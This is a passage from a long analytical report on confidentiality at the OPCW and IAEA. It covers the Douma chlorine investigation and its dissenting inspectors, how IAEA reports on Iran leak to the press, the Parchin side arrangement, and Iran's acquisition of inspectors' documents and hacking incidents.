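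Russia has not contested the chlorine itself. In May 2019 it told the United Nations it accepted that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and two years later Syria called them "two chlorine cylinders" in a letter to the OPCW. After that, the argument was mostly about how the cylinders had got there.

### The 2023 finding and the governments

The IIT investigated Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. The OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Mi-8 or Mi-17 helicopter of the Syrian air force dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April 2018. The helicopter had left Dumayr airbase and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian army unit. The gas killed 43 people, whom the investigators identified by name.

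The investigators drew on 66 witness statements, 70 samples and more than 19,000 files. Fourteen witnesses confirmed the time of the attack. Flight records showed five helicopters leaving Dumayr between 19:00 and 19:23 and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. Of the seven bases within range, only Dumayr had observed activity in that hour.

Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria and shared control of the airspace over Douma. The IIT blamed Syria because it had credible information that Syria's Tiger Forces had seven such helicopters, concluded that these were at Dumayr, and found nothing conclusive to suggest that another air force was flying the helicopters over Douma. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it is less direct than the chemistry. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, and the IIT has no power to convict anyone.

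Arias went slightly further than his investigators. In UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, he said the evidence had "refuted all other alleged scenarios", while the IIT had called manual placement "highly unlikely" and unsupported by any evidence. The IIT also belongs to the organisation whose earlier work it was reviewing. It engaged ten outside specialists to meet that concern, but this will not satisfy a sceptic who distrusts the whole Secretariat.

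Syria and Russia said that the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had helped the rebels stage the attack with Western support, and argued that Syria had nothing to gain from using chemical weapons. Syria did not answer the IIT's requests for evidence or let it visit the buildings. Russia called the decision to set up the team unlawful and sent no evidence either. The United States, Britain and France blamed Syrian government forces from the start and bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week before the FFM first visited one of the buildings. They therefore had an interest in a finding against Syria, while Syria and Russia had an interest in the opposite finding.

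In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an airstrike the month before had destroyed both cylinders, which it had promised to keep safe for its own investigation. It never shared the results of that investigation. The government that had refused access to the two buildings fell in December 2024, which removed the main obstacle to visiting them. Several sources had told the IIT that medical staff and rescuers who knew about the attack had faced threats, and some of those witnesses may now be willing to talk. But if the airstrike did destroy the cylinders, nobody can examine them again.

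### The complaint of suppressed dissent

Henderson wrote in his March 2019 complaint to Arias that the inspectors who had gone to Douma left Syria agreeing that there were serious inconsistencies in the findings. He said managers then gave the work to a "core team", which had interviewed witnesses in Turkey, and the conclusion was completely reversed. According to Henderson, only one author of the final report, a paramedic, had worked in Douma. Alex told Steele that all but one member of the Douma team had agreed with Henderson about the cylinders.

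The leaked emails support only part of this. They show a real argument, mostly calm in tone, and a leader who said most of his team backed him. The claims about what the rest of the Douma team believed come from the two men, and no list of the inspectors who shared their doubts has become public. But the OPCW has not contradicted Henderson's account of who wrote the final report.

Arias replied that the two men had missed the last six months of the investigation, when most of the analysis took place. In that period the FFM obtained the three engineering studies, added material from five more witnesses, and kept analysing evidence until February 2019. This answers the charge that the final report simply repeated a conclusion fixed in July 2018, but not Henderson's question of why managers left out people who had seen the site and wanted to continue.

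In May 2019 the OPCW (2019) replied in writing to questions from Syria and Russia about the FFM's work, including Syria's technical comments on the final report. A second exchange, after the leak inquiry, was less satisfactory. Syria's *Note Verbal* (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, 2020) listed eleven questions. Syria pointed out that the OPCW's own notification of 27 April 2018 had named Henderson as a member of the team visiting a warehouse in Douma. It also asked for copies of the three experts' reports with the names blacked out. The OPCW repeated that Whelan (Inspector B) had belonged to the FFM and Henderson had not, but did not address the notification, the request for the reports, or the question of who had written the final report.

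Syria also asked about a meeting on 5 July 2018, the day before the interim report appeared. Henderson had told the United Nations that three American officials briefed the FFM that day on what they considered proof of the attack. The OPCW neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that its Executive Council had asked all member states to give the FFM relevant information and that it met with states on that basis. Russia had also presented its case, flying witnesses from Syria to The Hague to dispute the attack, Arab News reported. It was proper for the team to hear from both governments, but a briefing while it was finalising its text was bound to look like pressure.

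Several matters remain open. Whelan's is the only known account of the toxicologists' June 2018 meeting. Outsiders cannot fully compare the three engineering studies with Henderson's. The IIT could not determine whether the rooftop cylinder struck a wall before it hit the floor, so it could not give a maximum height for the drop. These gaps justify criticism of how the OPCW ran and explained the investigation, but they do not make it more plausible that someone placed the cylinders by hand.

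### Whether the two men were whistleblowers

Supporters of Henderson and Whelan call them whistleblowers. Arias told member states in February 2020 that they were "not whistleblowers", and Henderson has rejected the label himself. Arias argued that both men had incomplete information, and he called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". Even if he was right about that, they could still be whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection usually depends on whether a person reasonably believed that he was reporting wrongdoing, because few employees can prove their case before they speak up.

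Arias also went beyond what his inquiry had examined. The OPCW told Syria's Permanent Mission that the investigators had looked only at whether staff had broken their duty of confidentiality, and had not assessed the content of the information. The best evidence against Henderson's theory appeared three years later, in the IIT's report. It cannot show that he was unreasonable in early 2019, although he could have seen at the time that the unexplained 500 metres was a weakness.

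The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which published Henderson's assessment, made the boldest case for disclosure in its *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission*. It argued that the OPCW had covered up a crime, the staging of an attack with the bodies of civilians, and that in most jurisdictions the duty to reveal this would override a secrecy agreement. The argument depends on the attack having been staged, or at least on good reason to believe it was, and the IIT found no evidence of staging. It also relies on national law, whereas OPCW employees work under the organisation's own rules.

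Whelan could make a more modest case, without claiming that the attack was staged, that managers left relevant facts out of a public report on which governments would rely. The emails about trace levels give this some support. Whether the omissions amount to wrongdoing is a matter of judgement, since editors cut interim reports for ordinary reasons and most of what Whelan found missing appeared in the final report.

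Whelan and Henderson complained through the hierarchy, up to Arias himself, and their complaints had some effect. The final report adopted much of Whelan's wording, and the OPCW passed Henderson's paper to the IIT, which considered it in detail and rejected it almost four years after he wrote it. But the two men could not take a scientific disagreement to anyone independent of the Director-General, because neither the Confidentiality Commission nor the tribunal in Geneva dealt with such disagreements.

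The confidentiality rules have no public-interest exception, so an employee needs the Director-General's express permission to show confidential information to an outsider, as the OPCW reminded Syria. An employee who believes that the Director-General has approved a misleading report would therefore need his permission to show outsiders the confidential documents that support that claim.

For the same reason, a disclosure can be a breach even if the person who made it is right. The rules protect the people and governments who gave the information, and they did not agree to let an inspector release it if his theory was correct. If someone had carried the cylinders upstairs by hand, Henderson would still have had no right to give Highly Protected files to university professors. The cylinders did fall from the air, but that does not make his breach worse, because the policy bases severity on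 motive and damage.

A public-interest exception might have covered only some of the disclosures. Henderson gave the professors those files to have a study done, before the final report existed and before he had taken his complaint to Arias, so it is hard to call that whistleblowing. Whoever sent his finished assessment to the Working Group, or the drafts and emails to WikiLeaks, has a better claim to being a whistleblower, because the internal complaints had already failed and those papers mostly concern how officials reached and worded a public finding.

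## How IAEA reports on Iran reach the press

Leaks are routine at the IAEA, whereas the OPCW treated the Douma leak as a scandal and investigated it. News agencies quote confidential IAEA reports on Iran several times a year, often on the day the IAEA sends them to governments, and no publicly known inquiry has identified who passes them on. The Board of Governors often releases the same reports some months later, so in most cases a leak only makes a report public sooner. In 2015, however, a reporter copied out an arrangement between Iran and the IAEA that the IAEA did not intend to publish.

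### From draft to headline

In 2009, after reports that it was holding back information on Iran, the agency explained how it prepares these documents. A team of experts writes several drafts until all the relevant staff and the Director General agree on the text (IAEA, 2009). The agency said it had given the Board all the information from third parties that it had checked against other sources and that the supplier allowed it to share with Iran. In effect, a supplier could keep its information out of a report by refusing permission. Iran has no such veto over what inspectors learn at its plants. The drafters leave out some technical details, which staff explain to member states in closed briefings.

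The agency then posts the report on GovAtom, a website where representatives of member states can read the Board's documents. In a 2021 letter of complaint, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954, Iran said that by its own count GovAtom had more than 1,000 users. They came from every member of the agency, not only the 35 on the Board, and some still had working accounts after leaving their country's mission. The Director General also sent the United Nations Security Council his reports on the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

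News agencies can obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within minutes of their circulation. On 5 June 2020 AFP, citing a confidential document, reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was almost eight times the nuclear deal's limit. Reuters quoted the IAEA's call for prompt access to places that Iran had closed to inspectors. In TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* (2020), Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that the report had leaked minutes after Board members received it, and that confidentiality at the IAEA was "absolutely not working". Russia often sides with Iran at the IAEA, but the same-day articles support his claim that the report leaked quickly. Western media had published a similar report that March.

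Many reports could leak, because the Director General reports before each quarterly Board meeting and whenever something important changes. On 1 March 2021, Grossi told the Board that he had issued 11 reports since his previous quarterly one (IAEA, 2021).

### The Natanz report of December 2020

One of these extra reports was about Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board later released it, so anyone can compare the official text with what the press printed.

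| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2020 | Iran tells the IAEA by letter that it will install three more cascades (linked groups) of IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz |
| 4 December 2020 | Grossi reports this to the Board and the Security Council; Reuters publishes the news the same day |
| 7 December 2020 | Iran complains to Grossi about former IAEA officials |
| 4 February 2021 | Iran sends Grossi its full complaint about confidentiality |
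| 4 March 2021 | The Board releases the December report |

The report, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), is one page long and marked "For official use only". It gives the date of Iran's letter, quotes a few words from it, and adds that the plant was already running thirty cascades of the older IR-1 centrifuge and one of the IR-2m. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, the nuclear deal allowed only IR-1s there, so Iran was already over the limit and planned to go further.

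Reuters' *Iran plans to install more advanced atomic centrifuges underground* (2020) reported the plan as a breach of the nuclear deal that would put pressure on Joe Biden, then US president-elect. Reuters added, as its own background, that Iran had apparently built the plant to withstand bombing. The official text contains nothing about the plant's depth or layout, or the design of the centrifuges.

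Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, objected that the agency had based its report on a confidential Iranian letter and that the press had the report before Board members could find it. Iran considers all its correspondence with the agency confidential, so in its view the letter had leaked too. But Press TV's *Tehran Vows to Legally Pursue Leakage of IAEA Confidential Report*, the Iranian state broadcaster's article on his protest, also quoted the report's main sentence. The wording matches the text the Board released three months later. Nobody seems to have questioned whether the leaked report was genuine.

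Gharibabadi said on state television that Iran would soon take legal action. In a letter to Grossi two months later, he warned that the agency may be legally responsible for breaches but mentioned no court case.

The Board released the report ninety days after Reuters quoted it, and the same text, IAEA (2021), also came out as a Security Council document. Because of the leak, the public learned ninety days early what governments had lawfully known from the first day. The American presidency changed hands in that time, so the early news may have mattered politically. It seems less likely to have harmed Iran's security or revealed a trade secret, since the only technical facts in the report are the type of centrifuge and the number of cascades.

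### The reports of 2026

The practice has continued since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran has not let inspectors back into those sites, so journalists have even more reason to want the agency's reports.

On Friday 27 February 2026, the week before a Board meeting, the IAEA sent its members a report. Reuters quoted it the same day in an article carried by the Cyprus Mail. The agency had seen regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. It also confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% there. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

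Iran had raised this danger as early as 2005, when it asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack in preparing its reports. But the leak to Reuters probably made little difference to the attackers. The United States sits on the Board and received the report directly, and President Trump had already massed forces in the region.

In June 2026 Reuters saw a draft resolution on Iran that the United States had written and circulated to other governments for support before another Board meeting, so the draft most likely reached Reuters through a diplomat. The same diplomats can read the agency's reports on GovAtom. This is a reason to suspect governments of leaking those reports too, though it does not prove they did.

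The press covered the agency's report of 13 November 2026 the day it went out. Reuters quoted the report in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). According to the report, the agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. Reuters also cited diplomats on where the plant might be, so its reporters had sources among the delegations as well as a copy of the report.

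The Associated Press (AP) also saw the leaked report, through which the public learned of an Iranian appeal for confidentiality. According to the AP story, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran had written to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. It asked the agency to make sure that nobody disclosed, misused or exploited such information.

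The Iranian news site Tabnak went further than the Western agencies. Its *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026; "Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council") published what it called the exclusive text. It gave the document number, GOV/2026/63, and a condensed Persian version in numbered paragraphs, with the dates and contents of several Iranian letters. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the full report was not yet public when that article was written, although the September report was.

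Tabnak did not reveal who supplied the document. Iran could read the report as a member of the agency, so the source could have been an Iranian official, but that is one of many possibilities. Such an official could argue that Iran is free to disclose information about its own programme, but the report also contained the agency's assessments, which Iran is not entitled to release.

### The Parchin arrangement

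Parchin is a military site near Tehran where Iran's critics suspected it had tested high explosives for a nuclear weapon more than a decade before the 2015 nuclear deal. In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a road-map for settling the agency's questions about past weapons work, with the details set out in separate confidential arrangements, one of which covered Parchin. At that point inspectors had not been inside the site since 2005, according to *Parchin*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, an American group critical of the arrangement.

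An AP reporter saw a draft of the Parchin arrangement in August 2015, while the United States Congress was deciding whether to reject the nuclear deal. The source would not hand over a copy but let the reporter transcribe the whole text. The transcript, Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections*, has the date 11 July 2015 and sets out these steps:

- Iran would give the agency photographs and videos of locations that both sides agreed on, "taking into account military concerns".
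- Iran would provide seven environmental samples from inside one building, and samples from two points outside the Parchin complex. Laboratories can find tiny traces of nuclear material in such samples.
- Iran would use its own "authenticated" equipment, built to the agency's specifications, and the agency's containers and seals. The agency would ensure the "technical authenticity" of the work.
- Afterwards the Director General, then Yukiya Amano, would visit as a guest of the Iranian government, and the two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

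Al Arabiya's *What the secret agreement between Iran and the U.N. says* (2015) pointed out that inspectors normally collect the samples themselves. AP published its story on 19 August, then removed some details from a later version. The Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015) reported that critics attacked AP's reporting and that AP released the transcript the next day.

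The text is probably genuine. Two unnamed officials told AP that the draft did not differ from the final agreement. Amano complained about how people had described the arrangement but did not call the document false. If the text had been forged, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, could more easily have complained about that. Instead, he protested on 25 August that Iran would not accept "any kind of leakage of classified information by anyone", as quoted in Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*.

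The opening line refers to the "Islamic State of Iran", while the signature block has the country's correct name, the Islamic Republic. This could be a mistake in the draft or in the copying. Because AP had no copy, nobody outside can check, and the only evidence that the draft matched the final version is still the word of the two anonymous officials.

The public argument was about what the text meant. VOA News' *Document* (2015) reported that the IAEA would let Iran inspect its own site. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the nuclear deal, called such claims incorrect. Her *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 20* reproduced Amano's statement that the arrangements were technically sound and followed long-established practice. It also cited Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, who thought it unusual for Iranian technicians to take the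 samples but saw no technical problem if inspectors watched in person, filmed the work, and supplied the swipes and bags. He added that the method would stop inspectors from contaminating the samples with traces from another country on their clothing.

Rauf's answer depends on inspectors being in the room, which the leaked text does not mention. Under that text, the agency could have ensured "technical authenticity" either with inspectors present or from a distance. Amano could have settled this by publishing the details, but he said he was legally obliged to keep them confidential, as he was for hundreds of similar arrangements with other countries. He could only assure people that the method was sound.

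In another error, Worthy News, a small Christian news site, reported that the leaked document contained evidence that Iran had tried to sanitise Parchin. The transcript contains no such evidence. The agency did raise that suspicion in a report of 27 August, which the Wisconsin Project quoted.

The source of this leak is also unknown, but far fewer people could have leaked this draft than could have leaked a report on GovAtom. Senator Lindsey Graham threatened to cut some American funding unless the agency gave the United States direct access to its agreements with Iran, which suggests that Washington had not received a copy through normal channels. The draft could have come from someone in the Secretariat, from the Iranian side, or from a government that had followed the talks closely.

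### Iran's complaint of 2021

Iran collected its objections in INFCIRC/954, which the IAEA published at Iran's request. By then Iran had been complaining for more than fifteen years. In a letter of 12 September 2005, it objected that the Western media always got the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met.

The 2021 letter first discusses the amount of detail in the reports. Iran relies on Article 5 of its safeguards agreement and on a clause in the accompanying technical arrangements. The clause lets the agency publish a list of Iran's nuclear facilities, along with the types of material and their amounts in effective kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment.

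For example, the agency estimated that before the June 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or roughly 159 effective kilograms (440.9 × 0.6²). About 196 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, would give the same figure. A reader who saw only effective kilograms could not tell these two stocks apart, although most people would want to know the difference. However, the clause limits only what the agency publishes, so it gives Iran little help against detailed reports to the Board.

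Iran next objects to GovAtom, arguing that the agency may inform the Board but not the whole membership, and that the agency should remind governments of their duty to protect what they read. Iran also accuses the Security Council of releasing reports before the Board has agreed to make them public.

In the letter, Iran also raises the issue of former officials who speak in public, and names Olli Heinonen, who had been the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards. It asks the agency to investigate Iran's repeated complaints against him, report the results to Iran, and find out whether former officials could still use GovAtom. Departing IAEA staff must affirm that they are taking no confidential safeguards documents with them.

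Iran does not mention anything specific that Heinonen disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge the accusation from the letter. The staff rule against passing on information applies to what a person learned through the job and that "has not been made public". A former inspector can therefore comment on a report that the Board has released, or explain in general how sampling works, as Rauf did in 2015 when defending an arrangement that Iran had signed. It is less clear whether he can comment on a report that has only leaked. Even if he read it in the newspaper, readers may take his comments as confirmation from someone who knows the files.

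Iran ended with thirteen proposals, including urgent meetings, regular briefings of the Board and the General Conference (the yearly meeting of all the agency's members), a visit by an Iranian delegation to see how the agency protects its files, and a section on confidentiality in the agency's annual reports. Other proposals would have changed how reports circulate.

| Iran's proposal | Likely effect on a leak like that of December 2020 |
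|---|---|
| Stamp every report "confidential" | Very little, since Reuters already knew that the report was confidential |
| Leave detailed findings out of reports and briefings | A leak would reveal less, but the Board might not learn which centrifuges Iran was installing |
| Send reports only to Board members | Fewer readers, but the United States would still be one of them |
| Overhaul GovAtom | The agency could close old accounts and might see who had opened a report |
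| Release reports only with Iran's consent | None on the leak, but Iran could have blocked the official release in March 2021 |
| Consider a Confidentiality Commission like the OPCW's | Iran could have had its complaint heard, but the commission would still have needed evidence of who leaked |

The overhaul of GovAtom looks the most useful of these. The Board would still get all the information it needs, and diplomats might hesitate to send a report to a journalist if they knew the agency was recording every download.

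### The agency's answers and the case for publicity

The IAEA circulated the 2021 letter "for information" and attached no reply. Its earlier statements answer parts of the complaint. In 2009 it said that its reports leave out some technical details but give the Board a full enough picture to decide what to do. Amano's 2015 statement shows that the agency accepts a legal duty of secrecy and will keep to it even when publication might help its own case. Neither statement addresses how many people can open a report through GovAtom.

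Iran has also accused Grossi himself of unauthorised disclosure. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna protested at his remarks about where Iran keeps its nuclear materials and facilities. Grossi has discussed such locations in public, saying in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels.

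One argument for publicity is that the agency can do little by itself. It cannot force a state to open a building. It can only report to the Board, which can pass a resolution or take the matter to the Security Council. These steps put more pressure on a state if parliaments, journalists and voters know what the inspectors found. When Congress debated the nuclear deal in 2015, its members had good reason to ask how the agency would examine Parchin. Publicity also makes it harder for a government to exaggerate what a confidential report contains, because others can check.

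This is a good argument for publishing reports, but a weaker one for leaking them. The Board could release a routine report on the day it receives it instead of three months later. The press would then have the whole text, not just passages chosen by a source or editor. If Iran is right that Article 5 requires its consent, that would be an obstacle, because a state that has broken its commitments has little reason to consent. Governments that favour publicity may therefore find it easier to let the leaks continue than to argue openly with Iran.

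The harm to inspections is harder to estimate. A state that expects its letters to leak to the press has a reason to write fewer of them and to tell inspectors less. Iran has said that breaches at the agency helped saboteurs, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), which would be a much more serious harm than embarrassment in the press. But the main reasons Iran gave in 2026 for not letting inspectors return to the bombed sites were the attacks and the threat of more. Better protection of reports would probably not have changed that decision.

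### Who broke Article 5

Article 5 is part of an agreement between Iran and the IAEA and binds only them, so whether a leak breaches it depends on who leaked.

If an IAEA employee gave the December 2020 report to Reuters, the agency communicated protected information to an outsider, and the employee broke the staff rules. If a diplomat did it, the diplomat's government did not break Article 5, and Iran could not sue it under that article, because the government never signed Iran's safeguards agreement. It would still have ignored the marking on the document and let down the agency and Iran.

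The agency could still be at fault in the second case if it failed to take "every precaution", because it has known since at least 2005 that its reports on Iran leak. It is hard to say that a website with more than 1,000 users, some of them no longer in their posts, meets that standard. The agency could reply that governments are entitled to read the reports and that it cannot police their embassies. This is true of the leak itself, but it doesn't explain why people who had left those embassies would still have accounts.

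The wording of Article 5 also supports Iran's objection to how many states can read the reports. The exception for the Board does not mention the other member states, yet they can read the same reports on GovAtom. The agency could answer that it has worked this way for years, and international lawyers do give weight to how the parties to a treaty have applied it. Iran foresaw this answer and stated in its letter that the agency's behaviour could not establish a practice. Iran's complaints since 2005 also make it difficult to claim that it agreed.

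The Natanz report is a partial exception. It concerned the nuclear deal, and Iran accepted in its letter that the agency had to keep the Board and the Security Council informed about the deal. Sending the report to the Council was therefore not a breach. But in its resolution on the deal, the Council also told the agency to protect confidential information, so Iran could still object to how widely the report circulated afterwards.

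The Parchin arrangement was never a routine report to the Board, so the exception for the Board does not cover whoever leaked it. If the source worked for the agency, the disclosure was a plain breach. Grossi made his public remarks openly as head of the agency, but it is debatable how much of what he said was still protected. News agencies had already reported from the February leak that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels, and the entrance is visible in commercial satellite images. Article 5 has no exception for facts that are already in the press, though, so Iran can argue that Grossi should not have confirmed them.

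The evidence suggests that the routine reports reach the press through member governments. Reporters cite diplomats in the same articles, and they obtain papers that governments wrote, such as the American draft resolution. In its 2021 letter, Iran named two channels, the GovAtom website and the member states that use it. Gharibabadi complained that the press had the Natanz report before Board members could find it. Someone inside the agency may have leaked it, but any early reader on GovAtom could also have sent it to Reuters before other members saw it. Iran's letter did not name a source for any leaked report, and Iran was still asking for the results of an investigation into Heinonen.

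The IAEA could make leakers easier to identify by giving each GovAtom user a copy with small differences in wording or layout. The OPCW numbers each copy of its most sensitive documents. Varying the copies would work best against someone who passed on a whole document, but news agencies mostly quote a few sentences, which a careful source can read out over the telephone. If the IAEA did trace a leak to a government, it would have to accuse a member, perhaps one with a seat on its Board.

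## Theft and spying by states at the two inspectorates

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA told its member states that Iran had obtained inspectors' private papers. Such papers contain what the inspectors suspect and what they intend to ask, so a government could learn far more from them than from newspaper reports about its own nuclear programme, which usually contain nothing new to it.

### The IAEA's files in Iran's hands

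The accusation came in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), a 22-page report. The Board of Governors had requested it the previous November, asking for an assessment of any undeclared nuclear material and a full account of Iran's cooperation. Much of the report concerns four sites where the IAEA believes Iran carried out or concealed undeclared nuclear work, most of it about twenty years ago.

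In paragraph 60 of its report, in the part on cooperation, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" "highly confidential documents belonging to the Agency". It added that this raised serious concerns about Iran's willingness to cooperate and could undermine the agency's work there. Reuters saw the report and quoted it in an article that NDTV published as *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The word "analysed" matters because it means the agency believed Iran had studied the documents as well as obtained them.

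Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the papers included questions inspectors planned to ask in coming inspections, which Reuters did not mention. David Albright is a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, and Andrea Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours heavy pressure on Iran. They are not neutral, but every member government had the IAEA report and could have exposed a false claim about its contents.

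IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi discussed the finding at a press conference on 9 June. He said the agency could determine "with all clarity" that Iranian authorities had its documents, and that the matter went back a few years. A reporter asked whether these were originally Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency. Grossi said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. His wording was loose, and he may have been describing the agency's files in general. If he meant the papers Iran obtained, Iran had also seen information that other governments supplied in confidence. That could endanger people, since a security service can work out whom to look for from a photograph taken inside a workshop.

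Iran had already replied on 3 June. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it called the language of paragraph 60 slanderous, complained that the agency had offered no proof, and demanded that the agency withdraw the accusation. "Slander" implies a denial, but Iran does not plainly state anywhere in the eighteen-page reply that it never had the papers, though it does plainly deny ever having undeclared nuclear material. Iran's complaint about proof is still fair, since the agency did not publish the evidence it called conclusive.

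The agency has not publicly explained how Iran obtained the papers or how it learned that Iran had them. Albright and colleagues noted that the report did not discuss how Iran obtained them. An employee may have passed them on, or a diplomat from a country that had received them. Iran may also have taken them from a computer in Vienna or in Iran. In May 2011 the Associated Press reported, citing diplomats, that the agency was looking into whether Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits. Iran denied tampering with them, and the agency published no result. Without knowing how Iran got the papers, people outside the agency cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

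### The papers from 2004 to 2006

Three years before the IAEA's finding, the Wall Street Journal published a similar story, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022). It reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, which the officials credited to "intelligence methods". They wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations. Their ideas included falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

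The evidence came from Israel, whose agents had taken the papers from a Tehran archive in January 2018. Daily Alert, a news digest that summarised the article, puts the haul at more than 100,000 documents and files. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Gchine Coverup Part 3*, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, then released the set that the newspaper had seen. Outsiders can therefore examine these papers, unlike the evidence behind paragraph 60. The institute accepted them as genuine and used them to extend its account of how Iran had deceived inspectors about the uranium mine at Gchine. But Israel chose which papers to show, and it wanted other governments to distrust Iran.

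It is unclear whether the two stories concern the same files. Grossi's "a few years ago" is an odd way to describe 2004 to 2006, unless he meant when the agency discovered the breach. The IAEA has a complete copy of the archive, according to Albright and colleagues, so the archive could be the source of the agency's evidence. If so, the 2025 finding would partly confirm the newspaper's story, because the agency's staff could compare the papers with their own originals. But if Iran obtained a second set of documents more recently, the agency had either one leak lasting many years or two separate leaks. The IAEA could settle this by publishing the date when Iran obtained the documents.

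### What an inspected party gains

Inspectors often ask questions to which they know part of the answer. Suppose an owner has moved 13 containers out of a warehouse, and inspectors who have a photograph of five of them ask how many he moved. If he hasn't seen their file, he must guess what they know, and they will catch him if he says two. Once he has seen it, he can say five, produce five sets of shipping papers and never mention the other eight. When the Wall Street Journal's story came out, Albright said, in a passage quoted by Daily Alert, that Iran could admit to what the agency already knew and "better hide what the IAEA does not yet know".

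The inspected party also gains time to clean up a site if it knows that inspectors are interested in it. Albright and colleagues write that Iran did this at all four sites in the 2025 report. Iran denies it and has an ordinary explanation for each site.

| Site | Clean-up, according to Albright and colleagues | Inspectors' visit | Result | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Late 2003 to early 2004 | 2004 | No environmental sampling possible | The city took the land for an expressway |
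| Varamin | 2004 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles | Workers altered one building for a new use |
| Turquzabad | 2018 to 2019 | 2019 | Man-made uranium particles | A tenant made small changes to the ground before returning the property |
| Marivan | 2019 to 2021 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles | Scrap collectors pulled down an abandoned building |

Nobody has publicly connected any of these clean-ups with the agency's stolen papers. Albright and colleagues think the agency's own request for access in 2019 prompted Iran to flatten part of the Marivan site. Asking permission to visit always gives a state some notice.

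The table also suggests that stolen files are of limited use to an inspected state. Inspectors found uranium particles at three of the four sites despite the alleged clean-up. A state that has read the inspectors' questions can prepare witnesses and forge invoices, but removing every particle from the soil is harder. Iran says saboteurs probably planted the particles found at Varamin and Turquzabad.

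Stolen files may also hurt the agency by making governments less willing to send the tips that inspectors partly rely on. A government that thinks Iran can read its tips has a good reason to stop sending them, but there is no public evidence that any government has stopped.

Iran faced no separate penalty for obtaining the documents. Before the Board voted in June 2025, Reuters reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany wanted to declare Iran in breach of its obligations over other failings described in the report. The resolution of 12 June (IAEA, 2025) noted the agency's conclusion that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the documents dropped out of the news.

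### Break-ins and attempted break-ins

Outsiders have tried to get into both agencies. The IAEA and the Dutch government announced or confirmed the two best-known cases, so the facts are less in doubt than those of Iran's acquisition.

| Date | Target | Suspect | Known loss | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | An old IAEA server | A group calling itself Parastoo | Contact details of more than a hundred experts | IAEA |
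| 2013 | IAEA computers in Vienna | Nobody named | None, according to the agency | IAEA |
| April 2018 | The OPCW's headquarters | Russian military intelligence (the GRU) | None known | Dutch government |
| May 2018 | OPCW employees, by deceptive email | The GRU | None known | British government |
| 2018, reported in 2020 | OPCW papers on the Salisbury poisoning | Unknown; Austria investigated its own officials | Papers that included the formula of the nerve agent | Financial Times |

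In the 2012 case, Parastoo posted the experts' contact details online and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. The agency confirmed the theft within days, expressed regret, and said the information had come from a server it had shut down some time earlier. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, said the thieves had not obtained sensitive information about inspections. Parastoo is the Persian word for a swallow, and the demand about Dimona suited Iran, but the thieves could have chosen both to mislead, and no government formally blamed the Iranian state.

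The loss was small compared with what the agency holds on nuclear plants, but it was unpleasant for the experts on the list because assassins had recently killed several Iranian scientists and some people in Iran blamed the agency. The agency had protected its important systems but overlooked an old machine. The 2013 infection was even less serious. The agency said it had affected some computers but exposed no data.

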